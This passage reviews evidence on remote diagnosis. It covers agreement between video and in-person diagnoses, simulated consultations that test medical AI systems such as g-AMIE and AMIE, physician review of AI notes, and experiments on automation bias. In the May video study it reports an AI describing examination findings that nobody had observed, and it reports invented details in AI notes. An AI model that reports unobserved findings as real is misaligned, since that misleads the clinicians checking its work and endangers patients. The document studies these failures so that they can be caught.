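*Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues, 2022) found that video and in-person diagnoses agreed for 86.9% of 2,393 patients at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The patients, nearly all adults, had a video visit for a new problem between March and June 2020 and then an in-person visit to the same department within 90 days. They were at home for the video visit with no helper or instruments, which might be expected to lower agreement.

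Agreement by specialty ranged from 77.3% in ear, nose and throat medicine to 96.0% in psychiatry and psychology. When Demaerschalk and colleagues grouped patients by disease instead, it ranged from 64.7% for diseases of the ear to 96.8% for tumours, although the ear figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 42.0% to 87.4%). Agreement was higher in specialist care (88.4%) than in primary care (81.3%), and this difference remained after adjustment for other factors. Agreement was also slightly higher in surgical departments (89.6%) than in non-surgical ones (85.8%), but this difference was no longer clear after adjustment.

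The primary care figure is the most relevant to a remote clinic, where patients arrive without a diagnosis. Some of Mayo's specialist patients had already been tested extensively elsewhere. A cancer specialist who receives a biopsy report before the video visit can identify the tumour without examining the patient.

The Mayo study's comparison is less strict than those in Catalonia and Brazil. The in-person visit came a median of 28 days after the video visit, so the illness could have changed and new test results could have arrived. The in-person clinician could also read the record of the video visit, which may have encouraged agreement. However, agreement among all video patients could be higher than the study found, because only about a third of eligible patients with a new problem returned in person, and those with simple problems may have had no reason to.

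Reviewers judged that 166 of the 313 mismatches could have caused illness or injury, and that 36 did. Six patients whose diagnoses did not match died within six months after data collection began. For five of them, the reviewers concluded that the death was unrelated to the video visit or that an in-person visit would not have prevented it.

Agreement can be this high without a hands-on examination because most diagnoses come from the patient's history. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite two older studies of new outpatients, in which the history was enough for a diagnosis in 82% and 76% of cases, and the physical examination settled the diagnosis in only 8% and 12%. This makes the Mayo result less reassuring for a reviewer. An AI that takes a good history already has most of the information behind the 86.9% agreement, and the reviewer's examination adds most in the few cases where the history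 is not enough. Agreement at Mayo was significantly lower when the in-person diagnosis depended on a physical examination, a tissue sample or neurological tests such as nerve conduction studies.

Perfect agreement is also too high a target. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite another study in which diagnostic concordance was 0.75 for telemedicine and 0.81 for face-to-face care. By that measure, most of telemedicine's shortfall from perfect agreement would also have occurred in person.

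A small trial in rural Indian clinics randomised the order of the remote and in-person visits. *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* reports that the remote and in-person diagnoses matched in 77 of 104 patients (74%), and the treatments in 83 (80%). A health worker assisted at the patient's end. Diagnostic agreement was 71% when the remote consultation came first and 76% when it came second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall result is close to the 78% in the Catalan study, though the patients and methods differ.

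### Sick children in Haiti

Researchers tested assessment by telephone, which conveys less information than video, in Haiti. Parents of sick children could call a night-time service, where a nurse questioned them and judged how ill the child was. A nurse then travelled to the home to examine the child and deliver medicine. *Development and evaluation of a clinical guideline for a paediatric telemedicine service* (2024) compares the two assessments in 320 children aged 10 or under.

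The nurses were good at recognising mild illness over the phone (kappa 0.78) and reasonably good at judging dehydration (0.69). Parents' reports of fever had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 69%. Fast breathing, a warning sign of pneumonia, was much harder to detect, with a sensitivity of 47% (95% confidence interval 21% to 72%) and a specificity of 89%.

None of the 320 children had a general danger sign, such as convulsions or being unable to drink, when a nurse saw them at home. This offers only limited reassurance, because the service sent severe cases straight to hospital without a paired examination. Five of the children it judged safe to visit at home also needed to go to hospital.

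The service later reserved home examinations for cases that the nurses found uncertain. *Evaluation of a Scalable Design for a Pediatric Telemedicine and Medication Delivery* (Klarman, Chi and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,043 cases under this system, of which 190 received a home examination. In these harder cases, kappa fell to 0.22 for mild illness and 0.24 for dehydration. A reviewer who sees only difficult cases should therefore expect less agreement than a study of unselected patients reports. Some of the fall may be statistical, since kappa tends to drop when most patients in a group are alike.

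Ten days later, 97% of the children had improved or recovered, compared with 95% when almost every non-severe case had a home examination. The two groups came from different years, and the second included an extra town, so the comparison cannot prove that skipping the examination was harmless. It does suggest that many mild cases do not need a home examination if somebody visits the doubtful ones.

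Paired records can also help to build an AI. Brintz, Klarman and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an AI-enabled predictive model to identify the 'sick child'*, used 683 pairs from the Haitian service to train a model that predicts from the telephone answers whether a child has more than a mild illness. Given one child who does and one who does not, the model would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. At one possible setting, it would flag 11% of cases for extra attention, and 38% of those flags would be right. The study used stored data, so no nurse checked the model's assessments while caring for a child.

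### Joints and muscles

Patients with a sore shoulder or knee can bend, lift and walk in front of a camera, so these problems suit video better than abdominal pain does. *Investigating the Use of Telemedicine by Health Care Providers* (Vincent, Charron and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies that compared remote and in-person assessment of musculoskeletal disorders. Remote and in-person diagnoses matched in 85.9% of patients. The pooled kappa across seven studies with 353 patients was 0.80.

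This evidence is strong for specialists and more limited for everyone else. The clinicians in the pooled studies were orthopaedic surgeons, physiotherapists and physiotherapy students, and in some studies they had scans or X-rays. Results also varied. Vincent and colleagues estimate that kappa in a new setting could lie between 0.52 and 0.92. Agreement on treatment ranged from a kappa of 0.91 for arm problems in one study to 0.43 for shoulder problems in another.

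Individual tests transfer to video less well than the overall diagnosis does. Vincent and colleagues report that orthopaedic tests, in which the clinician usually moves or presses the joint, are less reliable or impossible at a distance. *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment*, a review of ten studies with 193 participants, found good results for range of motion and pain but unacceptably low validity for clinical observations. As at Mayo, the patient's history probably makes up for much of what the video examination lacks.

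*The utility of physiotherapy assessments delivered by telehealth*, a small knee study, found that remote and in-person assessors agreed on 83% to 98.8% of individual findings, including a test of the ligament on the inner side of the knee. They agreed on the exact diagnosis in only 67% of patients, but on a similar diagnosis in 89%. A difference between similar diagnoses may not matter if both lead to the same exercises, but it matters more if one of them needs surgery.

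The largest gap concerns red flags, such as signs of a tumour, an infection or pressure on the spinal cord. Vincent and colleagues found no data on how well remote assessment detects them, and none of the studies they reviewed reported a patient with serious disease. In a later study, *Agreement Between Video-Based and In-Person Assessment in Patients with Knee Pain* (2026), video and in-person assessors chose the same diagnosis in 43 of 45 patients, and the video assessors identified every case in the "red flag" category. A sample of 45 patients cannot have included enough such cases to show that video is safe. The video assessments also took longer, at 37.8 minutes compared with 28.9 in person.

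### What the helper and the instruments add

An otoscope lets the reviewer see the eardrum, which a laptop camera cannot show. This may explain why ear disease had the lowest agreement at Mayo, where clinicians had no instruments, while in Cardona video was enough for most ear, nose and throat complaints. The patients were too different for a direct comparison, however. Even with an otoscope, the remote doctor in Brazil could not see the eardrum properly in 130 of 690 children, compared with 71 for the doctor in the room.

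Digital stethoscopes have been less successful. They amplify crying and background noise along with the breath sounds. In Brazilian infants, crying and restlessness spoiled 250 checks with the device and 29 with an ordinary stethoscope, with each type of heart or lung sound counted as a separate check. Difficulty with sound was also the most common instrument problem in Cardona.

Thermometers do not always improve on a parent's judgement of fever. The Brazilian device, which has an infrared forehead thermometer, had a sensitivity of 51% for fever, compared with 91% for parents' reports in Haiti. However, the parents raised more false alarms, and the two studies had different patients and standards.

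Someone has to hold these instruments in the right place, and a sick toddler's parent may struggle to do it. The helper was a paediatric nurse in Cardona and a junior doctor in Brazil, so both sets of results apply to examinations with a fairly skilled person on site. A volunteer with a few hours' training might get poorer pictures and sounds, and the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the chest is normal or the stethoscope was badly placed.

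Evidence on how much the helper contributes is limited. Vincent and colleagues found similar diagnostic agreement with and without one, but they compared different studies, mostly of adults who could follow instructions. In *A Risk Management Framework for Triadic Telemedicine (RMFTT)*, Gamus, Chodick and colleagues (2026) warn that the helper takes on several jobs at once, from measuring vital signs to passing on the patient's concerns, often without an agreed standard of training. They report finding no study of diagnostic accuracy with a nurse in this role, but their search was selective, and the Catalan study, published nine months earlier, is such a study.

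A helper with clinical training can also act on what the reviewer notices. *Child public health interventions for conflict-affected populations* describes a service in Somalia where remote specialists supported clinicians with little paediatric experience. The specialists' advice led to significant changes in the care of 64% of the children referred to them. In 25% of cases, they helped to diagnose a life-threatening condition that the clinicians on site had initially missed. Of these studies, this one is the closest to expert review of an AI's assessments, although the specialists were reviewing those of local clinicians. The study was not paired, so nobody measured how many conditions the specialists also missed. Deaths and losses to follow-up fell compared with the year before, but other changes could have contributed.

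### Which signs carry over

Light, skin tone and bandwidth can affect what the reviewer sees, but these studies provide little evidence on their effects. The Catalan paper does not separate poor lighting from other camera problems. Wagner and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity because the hospitals did not collect it, so they could not test whether the remote doctor missed more rashes on darker skin. The average sensitivity was 58%, but it could have been lower for some children.

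Studies with this design are unlikely to test the kind of connection that a remote valley depends on, because the doctor has to be close enough to examine the patient in person straight after the video examination. Half of the studies in the pooled musculoskeletal results also used technology built for telemedicine. Even in Cardona, the families who had concerns mostly mentioned sound, connection and picture quality.

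The table combines the paired results with what the examination physically requires. Where a study measured only a related finding, the entry says so.

| Sign | How well it carries over video | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | Well if someone points the camera at it; easily missed elsewhere on the body | Sensitivity 58%, specificity 97% (Wagner and colleagues); video was enough for 20 of 23 skin complaints (Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues) |
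| Throat | Moderately, with a good light and a helper | Sensitivity 53%, specificity 79% (Wagner and colleagues) |
| Eardrum | Moderately with a video otoscope; not at all without one | Sensitivity 64%, specificity 89% where both doctors could see it (Wagner and colleagues) |
| Breathing effort | Uncertain; the chest is visible, but the Catalan and Brazilian studies give no separate figure | By telephone only, sensitivity for fast breathing was 47% (*Development and evaluation of a clinical guideline for a paediatric telemedicine service*) |
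| Lung sounds | Poorly, especially in crying infants | Sensitivity 37%, specificity 95% for abnormal sounds (Wagner and colleagues) |
| Abdominal tenderness | Poorly; the reviewer depends on the helper's hands and the patient's reaction | No direct measure; video was enough for 1 of 11 stomach or bowel complaints (Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues) |
| Joint stability | Partly; some tests can be adapted, while others need the clinician's hands | Agreement of 83% to 98.8% on single knee findings in a small study (*The utility of physiotherapy assessments delivered by telehealth*) |
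| Neurological signs | Mixed; movement and speech are visible, but some tests need touch | No sensitivity figure; some tests are impossible remotely (Vincent and colleagues) |

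## Simulated consultations with physicians and AI

Simulated consultations include an AI system, unlike the studies that pair video with in-person examination, but they replace those studies' real patients with trained actors. The AI system and a group of clinicians each consult with the same actor, who plays a patient from a script, and researchers compare their diagnoses with the one that the script specifies.

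Simulated consultations come from medical training, where candidates in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) move through timed stations. At each station, an actor presents a problem and an examiner marks the candidate against a checklist. The format suits research on AI because the correct diagnosis is known from the start, whereas in a clinic it may be based on a chart that the AI's suggestions have influenced. The actor can also present the same complaint to an AI and to several clinicians, without any risk that a wrong answer will harm a patient.

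Patients in simulated consultations are actors who do not have the illness they portray. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the full script for a 38-year-old woman with gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining. The actor holds her upper abdomen, points below the breastbone if asked where it hurts, and grimaces when she mentions nausea. If asked about medicines, she reveals that she has taken ibuprofen almost daily for two weeks. That detail strongly supports the diagnosis, but a clinician who pressed on her abdomen would learn only what the script told her to show. The checklist for this case also gives credit for looking for pallor, which an actor cannot produce on request.

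Scripted cases also involve disease far more often than ordinary clinic visits do. In each of the five groups of complaints that Nagda and colleagues used, only two cases involved a problem that had already cleared up. An error rate measured on such scripts is therefore a poor estimate of the same AI's error rate in a remote clinic.

### An AI that holds back its advice

Google's 2025 study tested approval before release using g-AMIE (guardrailed-AMIE), the version of AMIE that interviews patients without advising them. It may not name a diagnosis or recommend any test, treatment or change of habits for that particular patient. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) explains that these are regulated activities, which a licensed professional must review and approve.

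*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a consultation in which the patient and the AI exchange typed messages in three phases. The AI first takes a general history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what it has learned, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the case. Before any reply reaches the patient, a second AI agent screens it for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.

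A third agent then drafts a SOAP note, a standard clinical format whose initials stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment and plan. It writes the first two parts from the transcript and derives the assessment and plan from those parts. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side and can edit everything except the transcript. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

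One published case shows both the strengths and the gaps of this process. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, which the script attributed to a peptic ulcer. When the AI read back its summary and asked what it had missed, the patient mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding that the AI had not asked about. The summary also left out the ibuprofen she took for headaches, although that drug can cause ulcers, so a reviewer could have missed it without reading the transcript. The draft plan called for an urgent endoscopy and an acid-suppressing drug. The reviewing physician added a warning to go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned or she saw blood, which was sensible but assumes that a hospital is within reach.

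### How g-AMIE compared with clinicians

The study used 60 scenarios, half of them involving conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance. Each actor played the same scenario three times: to g-AMIE, to one of 20 primary care physicians early in their careers, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results without knowing whether an AI or a person had produced them. A separate panel of 19 physicians then judged the work as it stood before and after review.

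g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 91.7% of scenarios. These figures warrant some caution because the diagnoses were graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Google model that g-AMIE runs on. However, the human panel also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses above those of both groups of clinicians.

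The AI asked about 64.2% of the red flags in the scripts, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40.0% and 51.7%. No good clinician would ask about every item on such a list, so a score below 100% is not necessarily a failure. The AI also often left the objective section empty, even though the actors could report readings such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure. The clinicians did better on this section, which matters a lot where a nurse has just taken those readings.

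The comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability, because taking a history by typing is awkward for them. In a pilot of 20 scenarios by Nagda and colleagues, physicians consulted by text, audio and video. An AI marker scored their history-taking at 57.5% by text and 77.5% by audio. The clinicians in the g-AMIE study also had no training in interviewing patients while withholding their opinion. The early-career physicians found this hard and avoided giving advice in 71.7% of scenarios, compared with 90.0% for the AI.

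Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. This saving is the study's main practical attraction for a region short of doctors, but the text consultations came from an earlier study, and the saving over an ordinary video call could be smaller. The figure also covers only the review itself. In 6.7% of scenarios the reviewer declined to send the message, which in practice would mean a further consultation. Reviews of g-AMIE took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' work, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

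### What the reviewers' edits achieved

The physicians' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse much more often than they improved them. The edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%, which means 4 improved, 13 got worse and 43 stayed the same. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. On diagnosis alone, these reviewers did worse than the error model's break-even point, although the panel rated quality rather than counting right and wrong answers.

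The same reviewers did better with the clinicians' notes. Their edits improved diagnostic quality in 20% of the early-career physicians' scenarios and in 16.7% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This fits the idea that a second check helps more when the first assessment is weaker. The paper also offers regression towards the mean as a possible explanation. A note that happens to score very high the first time will tend to score lower when rated again, and a low-scoring note will tend to score higher, whatever the reviewer did. Having the panel rate some unedited notes twice would show how much of the change was due to this effect.

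The panel also judged the reviewer's final decision about whether to send the message and in what form, and considered it appropriate in only 50.0% of g-AMIE's scenarios. In another 43.3%, the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% the panel did not have enough information to decide. Reviewers' decisions were appropriate even less often in the clinicians' cases, at 40.0% and 28.3%. So the weak point was often the review rather than the AI's interview. A service that reports only how often reviewers accept the AI's message would miss this, because they accepted it, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

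Some of the reviewers' other changes look more useful than their changes to the diagnosis. They often added an escalation, such as a referral to more urgent care. The panel found several cases that needed escalation and did not get it, but few that got it needlessly, so adding escalations was at least a step in the right direction. The reviewers' edits also tended to improve the follow-up arrangements, but they generally worsened the choice of tests, which the AI handled well unaided.

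Invented or misremembered details appeared in 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes, compared with 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, the AI missed the patient's report of pain in the upper right abdomen and then used the supposed absence of this pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Reviewers can easily correct an error like this with the transcript alongside, and a qualitative check found that they consistently corrected such details. These corrections are probably the study's best evidence for keeping a human check, and the diagnostic scores do not capture them.

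Many of the remaining edits were stylistic. Reviewers shortened the AI's long notes, often by deleting its reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another. This makes a note quicker to read but removes what the next clinician would need to challenge the diagnosis.

### Why the result calls for caution

The paper gives several reasons not to conclude that physician review is useless. The reviewers had general instructions but no training in the task. They did not know which clinic or health system they were supposed to be working in, so they could not tell which tests were available. In interviews, seven of them described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. The panel may have marked down changes that made sense for one of those purposes.

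The reviewers also had only two options: sending the message or requesting a follow-up. In the interviews they asked for others, including calling the patient, ordering a test before deciding and arranging emergency transport. They said they would always want to verify some red flags and examination findings themselves. These all involve live contact with the patient, which the study did not allow. Its disappointing result therefore applies to store-and-forward review of a text conversation, and is weak evidence about reviewers who can ask the patient further questions.

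Lack of training and a cramped interface are real handicaps, but a better service could remove them. The disagreement between the reviewers and the panel is more serious. If experienced physicians cannot agree on whether an edit improved a note, a service that depends on one physician's edits has a problem that training may not solve. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which paid for the study and has an interest in showing that its AI performs well. The finding that review did not reliably help is less obviously in the company's interest, since the study set out to promote the review process.

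### Live video in May: physicians ahead

Text chat leaves out most of what a camera can show. In 2026, two Google studies tested AI on live video calls and compared it with physicians who conducted the same consultations themselves. No physician reviewed the AI's work, so the studies bear only indirectly on expert review, by showing whether a physician on a video link can see or find out things that the AI cannot.

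In May, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AI co-clinician. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) present it as research towards an AI that works under a physician's authority, although the system ran consultations alone in the study. One of its agents talks to the patient and watches the video, while a second keeps track of possible diagnoses and tells the first what to ask or examine next.

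Physicians at two American academic centres wrote 20 scenarios in which sights or sounds mattered to the diagnosis. Ten junior doctors played the patients, because imitating a positive examination finding takes medical knowledge. For half of the scenarios, a second actor also played the patient, so the AI had 30 encounters and a group of three experienced physicians had 30 between them. The study also tested GPT-Realtime, a voice model from OpenAI, and a version of the AI without the planning agent.

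The physicians equalled or beat the AI on every general measure. Their lists of diagnoses scored 84% against 73% for the AI, and their management plans 90% against 82%. The gaps were wider on checklists written for each case, where the physicians scored 73% against 51% for physical examination and 87% against 67% for detecting red flags. The two were level only on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. GPT-Realtime did far worse than either, scoring 20% for detecting red flags, so a result for one AI system is weak evidence about another.

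Some of the AI's examinations were impressive. It watched a patient use an asthma inhaler, noticed three mistakes and corrected them. It had another patient press below the ribs while breathing in, which reproduced a classic test for gallbladder disease. It also made some odd mistakes, such as telling a patient to follow its finger with their eyes even though it has no body. In a case of pancreatitis, the actor pointed to the navel and the AI took this to mean the area above it. In a case of depression, it did not properly ask about self-harm.

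The most important failure for a distant reviewer is what Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion". The AI sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, because they fitted the case. For example, it described what a chest sounded like when nobody had listened to it. In a written record, an invented finding looks the same as a real one and would tend to support the AI's diagnosis, so a reviewer with only the note would probably be more confident in a wrong assessment. Shah and colleagues recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and link conclusions to the moment in the recording that supports them. A reviewer could then check a doubtful finding in seconds.

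The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. The actors graded the consultations themselves and knew when they were speaking to a physician. The three physicians worked at teaching hospitals and knew they were being assessed, and doctors tend to practice at their best when they are. But the actors were easier to examine than most patients because, as junior doctors, they knew what "press under your right ribs" means and how to describe the result.

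### Live video in August: the AI ahead

Three months later, Nagda and colleagues reported the opposite result for AMIE (Video), a newer system that adds a third agent that only watches and listens. The agent that speaks works from the last five seconds of video so that it can answer quickly. The watching agent keeps a running list of its observations, so that a cough at the start of the call is still considered at the end.

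Fifteen professional actors acted out 100 scenarios with AMIE (Video), a text-only version and ten primary care physicians on video. Twenty other physicians graded the recordings. AMIE (Video) ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the physicians. It included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 98% of scenarios, compared with 90% for the physicians, a difference that chance could explain. Consultations with AMIE (Video) and with the physicians both took about nine minutes.

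The largest difference was in guiding patients through a physical examination, for which the graders gave the AI 72% and the physicians 39%. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes this as expert-level performance in simulated consultations.

The table sets the two studies side by side, using the scores from their case-specific checklists.

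| Skill | AI, May | Physicians, May | AI, August | Physicians, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |

The studies used different checklists, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, better AI cannot explain the whole reversal, because the physicians' scores fell by more than the AI's rose on all three skills. The May study compared the AI with three academic specialists in internal medicine, while the August study compared it with ten physicians who had practiced for an average of 4.5 years. The May scenarios were also chosen for their visual clues, and the two studies used different graders with different tasks. A remote service would want to know which group of physicians its own reviewers resemble.

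The August physicians seem to have done little examination. Nagda and colleagues observe that they often relied on talking, perhaps because they were used to leaving the examination for an in-person visit. On guiding an examination, they scored below even the text-only AI, which got 51% without seeing the patient. The gap seems to reflect the physicians' habits more than what they could see. A checklist of manoeuvres for each complaint might raise a reviewer's score at very little cost, and it would also assist the on-site helper.

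The camera rules may also have affected the results. The physicians had to keep their cameras off to match the AI, which has no face. They could see the patients but could not show them how to hold an arm or where to press. The patients in the May study could not see their physicians either. A reviewer in a real service can demonstrate a movement and build trust in ways that a voice alone cannot. Even with the cameras off, the actors tended to prefer the physicians for rapport and partnership, though those differences were not statistically significant.

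### What video added to the diagnosis

The text-only version of AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of scenarios, one percentage point below the version with a camera, so the extra examination made almost no difference to diagnostic accuracy. At Mayo Clinic, too, most diagnoses seem to have come from the patient's history, and scripted cases, which are written so that a clinician can solve them, are likely to depend on the history even more. Nagda and colleagues note that their scenarios were not designed to make text consultations fail, and that accuracy on such cases may be close to its ceiling.

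Video should matter most when a patient's words conflict with what the camera shows, for instance when a patient names one medicine while holding up the box of another, or says they are fine while struggling for breath. Few scripts contain such conflicts. A study in which most cases can be solved by asking questions can't measure the value of video, so it doesn't show that a remote clinic can do without a camera.

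The choice of cases also limited the study, which left out children, skin disease, pregnancy, intimate examinations and hospital patients, partly because actors cannot display the signs. Yet skin complaints were among those best suited to video in the paired studies, and a sick child is one of the most likely reasons to call a remote service. Illnesses of old age were under-represented because older actors were hard to recruit and video calls require some digital skill.

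Outside the consultations, Nagda and colleagues gave the AI 500 short tests on recognizing clinical signs, more than half of them made from online videos of real patients. An AI grader marked the answers. The system scored 91% on visible eyelid lesions and 88% on swelling and other changes in the shape of the abdomen, but only 29% on signs of the patient's mood, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flicker of the eyes that can point to a disorder of the brain or inner ear. Physicians did not take the same tests, so it is unclear how many of these signs a reviewer would have caught on a compressed video feed.

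The AI also struggled with fine anatomical detail. In one consultation, a patient moved the left knee when the right was the problem, and the AI did not notice. It waits for the patient to finish speaking, so it cannot interrupt to correct someone who is doing a test wrongly. A physician watching live or a nurse in the room could notice such mistakes and interrupt.

### Does the reviewer still add anything?

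These studies could be read as showing that a physician on a video link has little to add. AMIE (Video) took a fuller history, examined more and named the right diagnosis more often than the physicians did. Google reports that AMIE also matched 21 primary care doctors in planning treatment in another blinded study with actors. In the g-AMIE study, where physicians reviewed an AI's work, their edits lowered diagnostic quality more often than they raised it. If an AI is wrong in 9% of cases, a reviewer who overrides 5% of its correct answers must catch just over half of its errors to keep overall accuracy from falling. The August results don't suggest that the average physician in that study would catch that many from the same video.

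The opposite reading starts from the physical signs that the actors in these studies could not show, such as an inflamed eardrum, a rigid abdomen or crackling lungs. The AI's high scores come from cases without those signs. Real patients may also respond to the AI differently. At the Boston clinic, a physician supervised patients' chats with AMIE by live video call, according to Google Research. Shah and colleagues point out that these patients rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than actors had. People who are frightened, confused or in pain may also give a poorer history, and all of these systems depend on the history.

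This second argument is sound, but it is a stronger case for a better examination than for a human reviewer. Nagda and colleagues list what ordinary video cannot provide, including listening to the chest, pressing deeply on the abdomen and looking inside an ear without a special device. Neither the AI nor a physician on a webcam can do these things. In the Brazilian study, even a paediatrician with a digital stethoscope missed most of the abnormal lung sounds that a colleague in the room could hear. A trained person beside the patient helps with real signs, and their findings could go to the AI as well as to the reviewer.

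In the g-AMIE study, physicians were good at removing invented details when they had the transcript, but poor at improving diagnoses that were already good. A service could therefore have reviewers focus on checking the evidence. The reviewer would confirm that each important finding was observed, ask the patient any missing red-flag questions and decide whether the case needs more urgent care. They would change the AI's leading diagnosis only for a stated reason, such as a new answer or finding. No study has tested this division of labour, and reviewers who mostly confirm findings may stop looking closely.

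None of the three studies tested whether a live link to the patient helps reviewers correct an AI assessment. The g-AMIE reviewers could not see or question the patient, and the physicians on video had no AI assessment to correct. Researchers would need to give the same AI assessments of real patients, each with a helper present, to reviewers with a live link and to reviewers with only the record. They would then need to check both groups' reviews against each patient's eventual diagnosis.

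## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

A remote reviewer often reads the AI's diagnosis before forming their own opinion, which can affect what they notice. Automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* traces to aviation research, can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the AI did not flag. A related habit is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study more often made the opposite error of worsening good diagnoses, so their edits provide little evidence on how often reviewers accept a wrong one. Researchers can measure this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, which helps to estimate the detection rate in the break-even calculation.

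### From average gains to planted errors

The first trials of language models measured only whether access to one helped. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Ba Srada and colleagues report median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

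Later trials were more favourable. NEJM Clinician reports that in a trial of 92 physicians making management decisions, those with GPT-4 did significantly better. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same written cases as the 2024 trial, but with a GPT-4 system built to set its analysis beside the physician's and comment on the differences. The 70 American physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. They did not outperform the AI alone in either order.

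AI advice can raise physicians' average scores and still make some of their answers worse. When physicians saw the AI's assessment after making their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. To study this kind of harm, researchers often plant errors in a known share of the advice, then count how much of the wrong advice clinicians accept and how much of the correct advice they reject. If clinicians also answer before they see the advice, researchers can tell whether the AI misled them or they already didn't know the answer.

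### Written cases with wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of this kind in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output, and some took part by video call. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

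Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These figures appear to be averages over all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the averages include people who never saw the errors.

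However, the trial had no group without AI. Physicians who ignored every flawed recommendation could still have scored lower than colleagues who benefited from correct advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than automation bias.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked how they would treat them. The AI, a prediction model rather than a language model, scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician handled three cases without the AI and six with it. In three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition.

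For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions. The wrong advice also made their treatment decisions worse. When a patient did not need a treatment, clinicians chose it 55% of the time, up from 40%, and when a patient did need one, they missed it 41% of the time, up from 31%.

### Misled, or wrong from the start

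A third experiment used the AI's own errors rather than planted ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

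The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Physician's answer | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 467 | 31 |
| Right before, wrong after | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong before, right after | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong before and after | 61 | 44 |

The advice cut the physicians' errors from 215 to 128, but they would have made only 92 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. They corrected 34% of CORA's errors and replaced 10% of its correct answers with wrong ones. At that rate of replacement, they would have had to correct about 73% of CORA's errors to match its accuracy.

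Automation bias explains only part of the shortfall. Of the 61 CORA errors that physicians missed, 17 involved physicians who gave up a correct answer. In the other 44, the physician had been wrong before seeing any advice. Even if every physician had kept every correct answer, they would have caught 52% of CORA's errors, still short of break-even. A service may therefore gain more by choosing reviewers who know the subject well than by only warning reviewers against trusting the AI.

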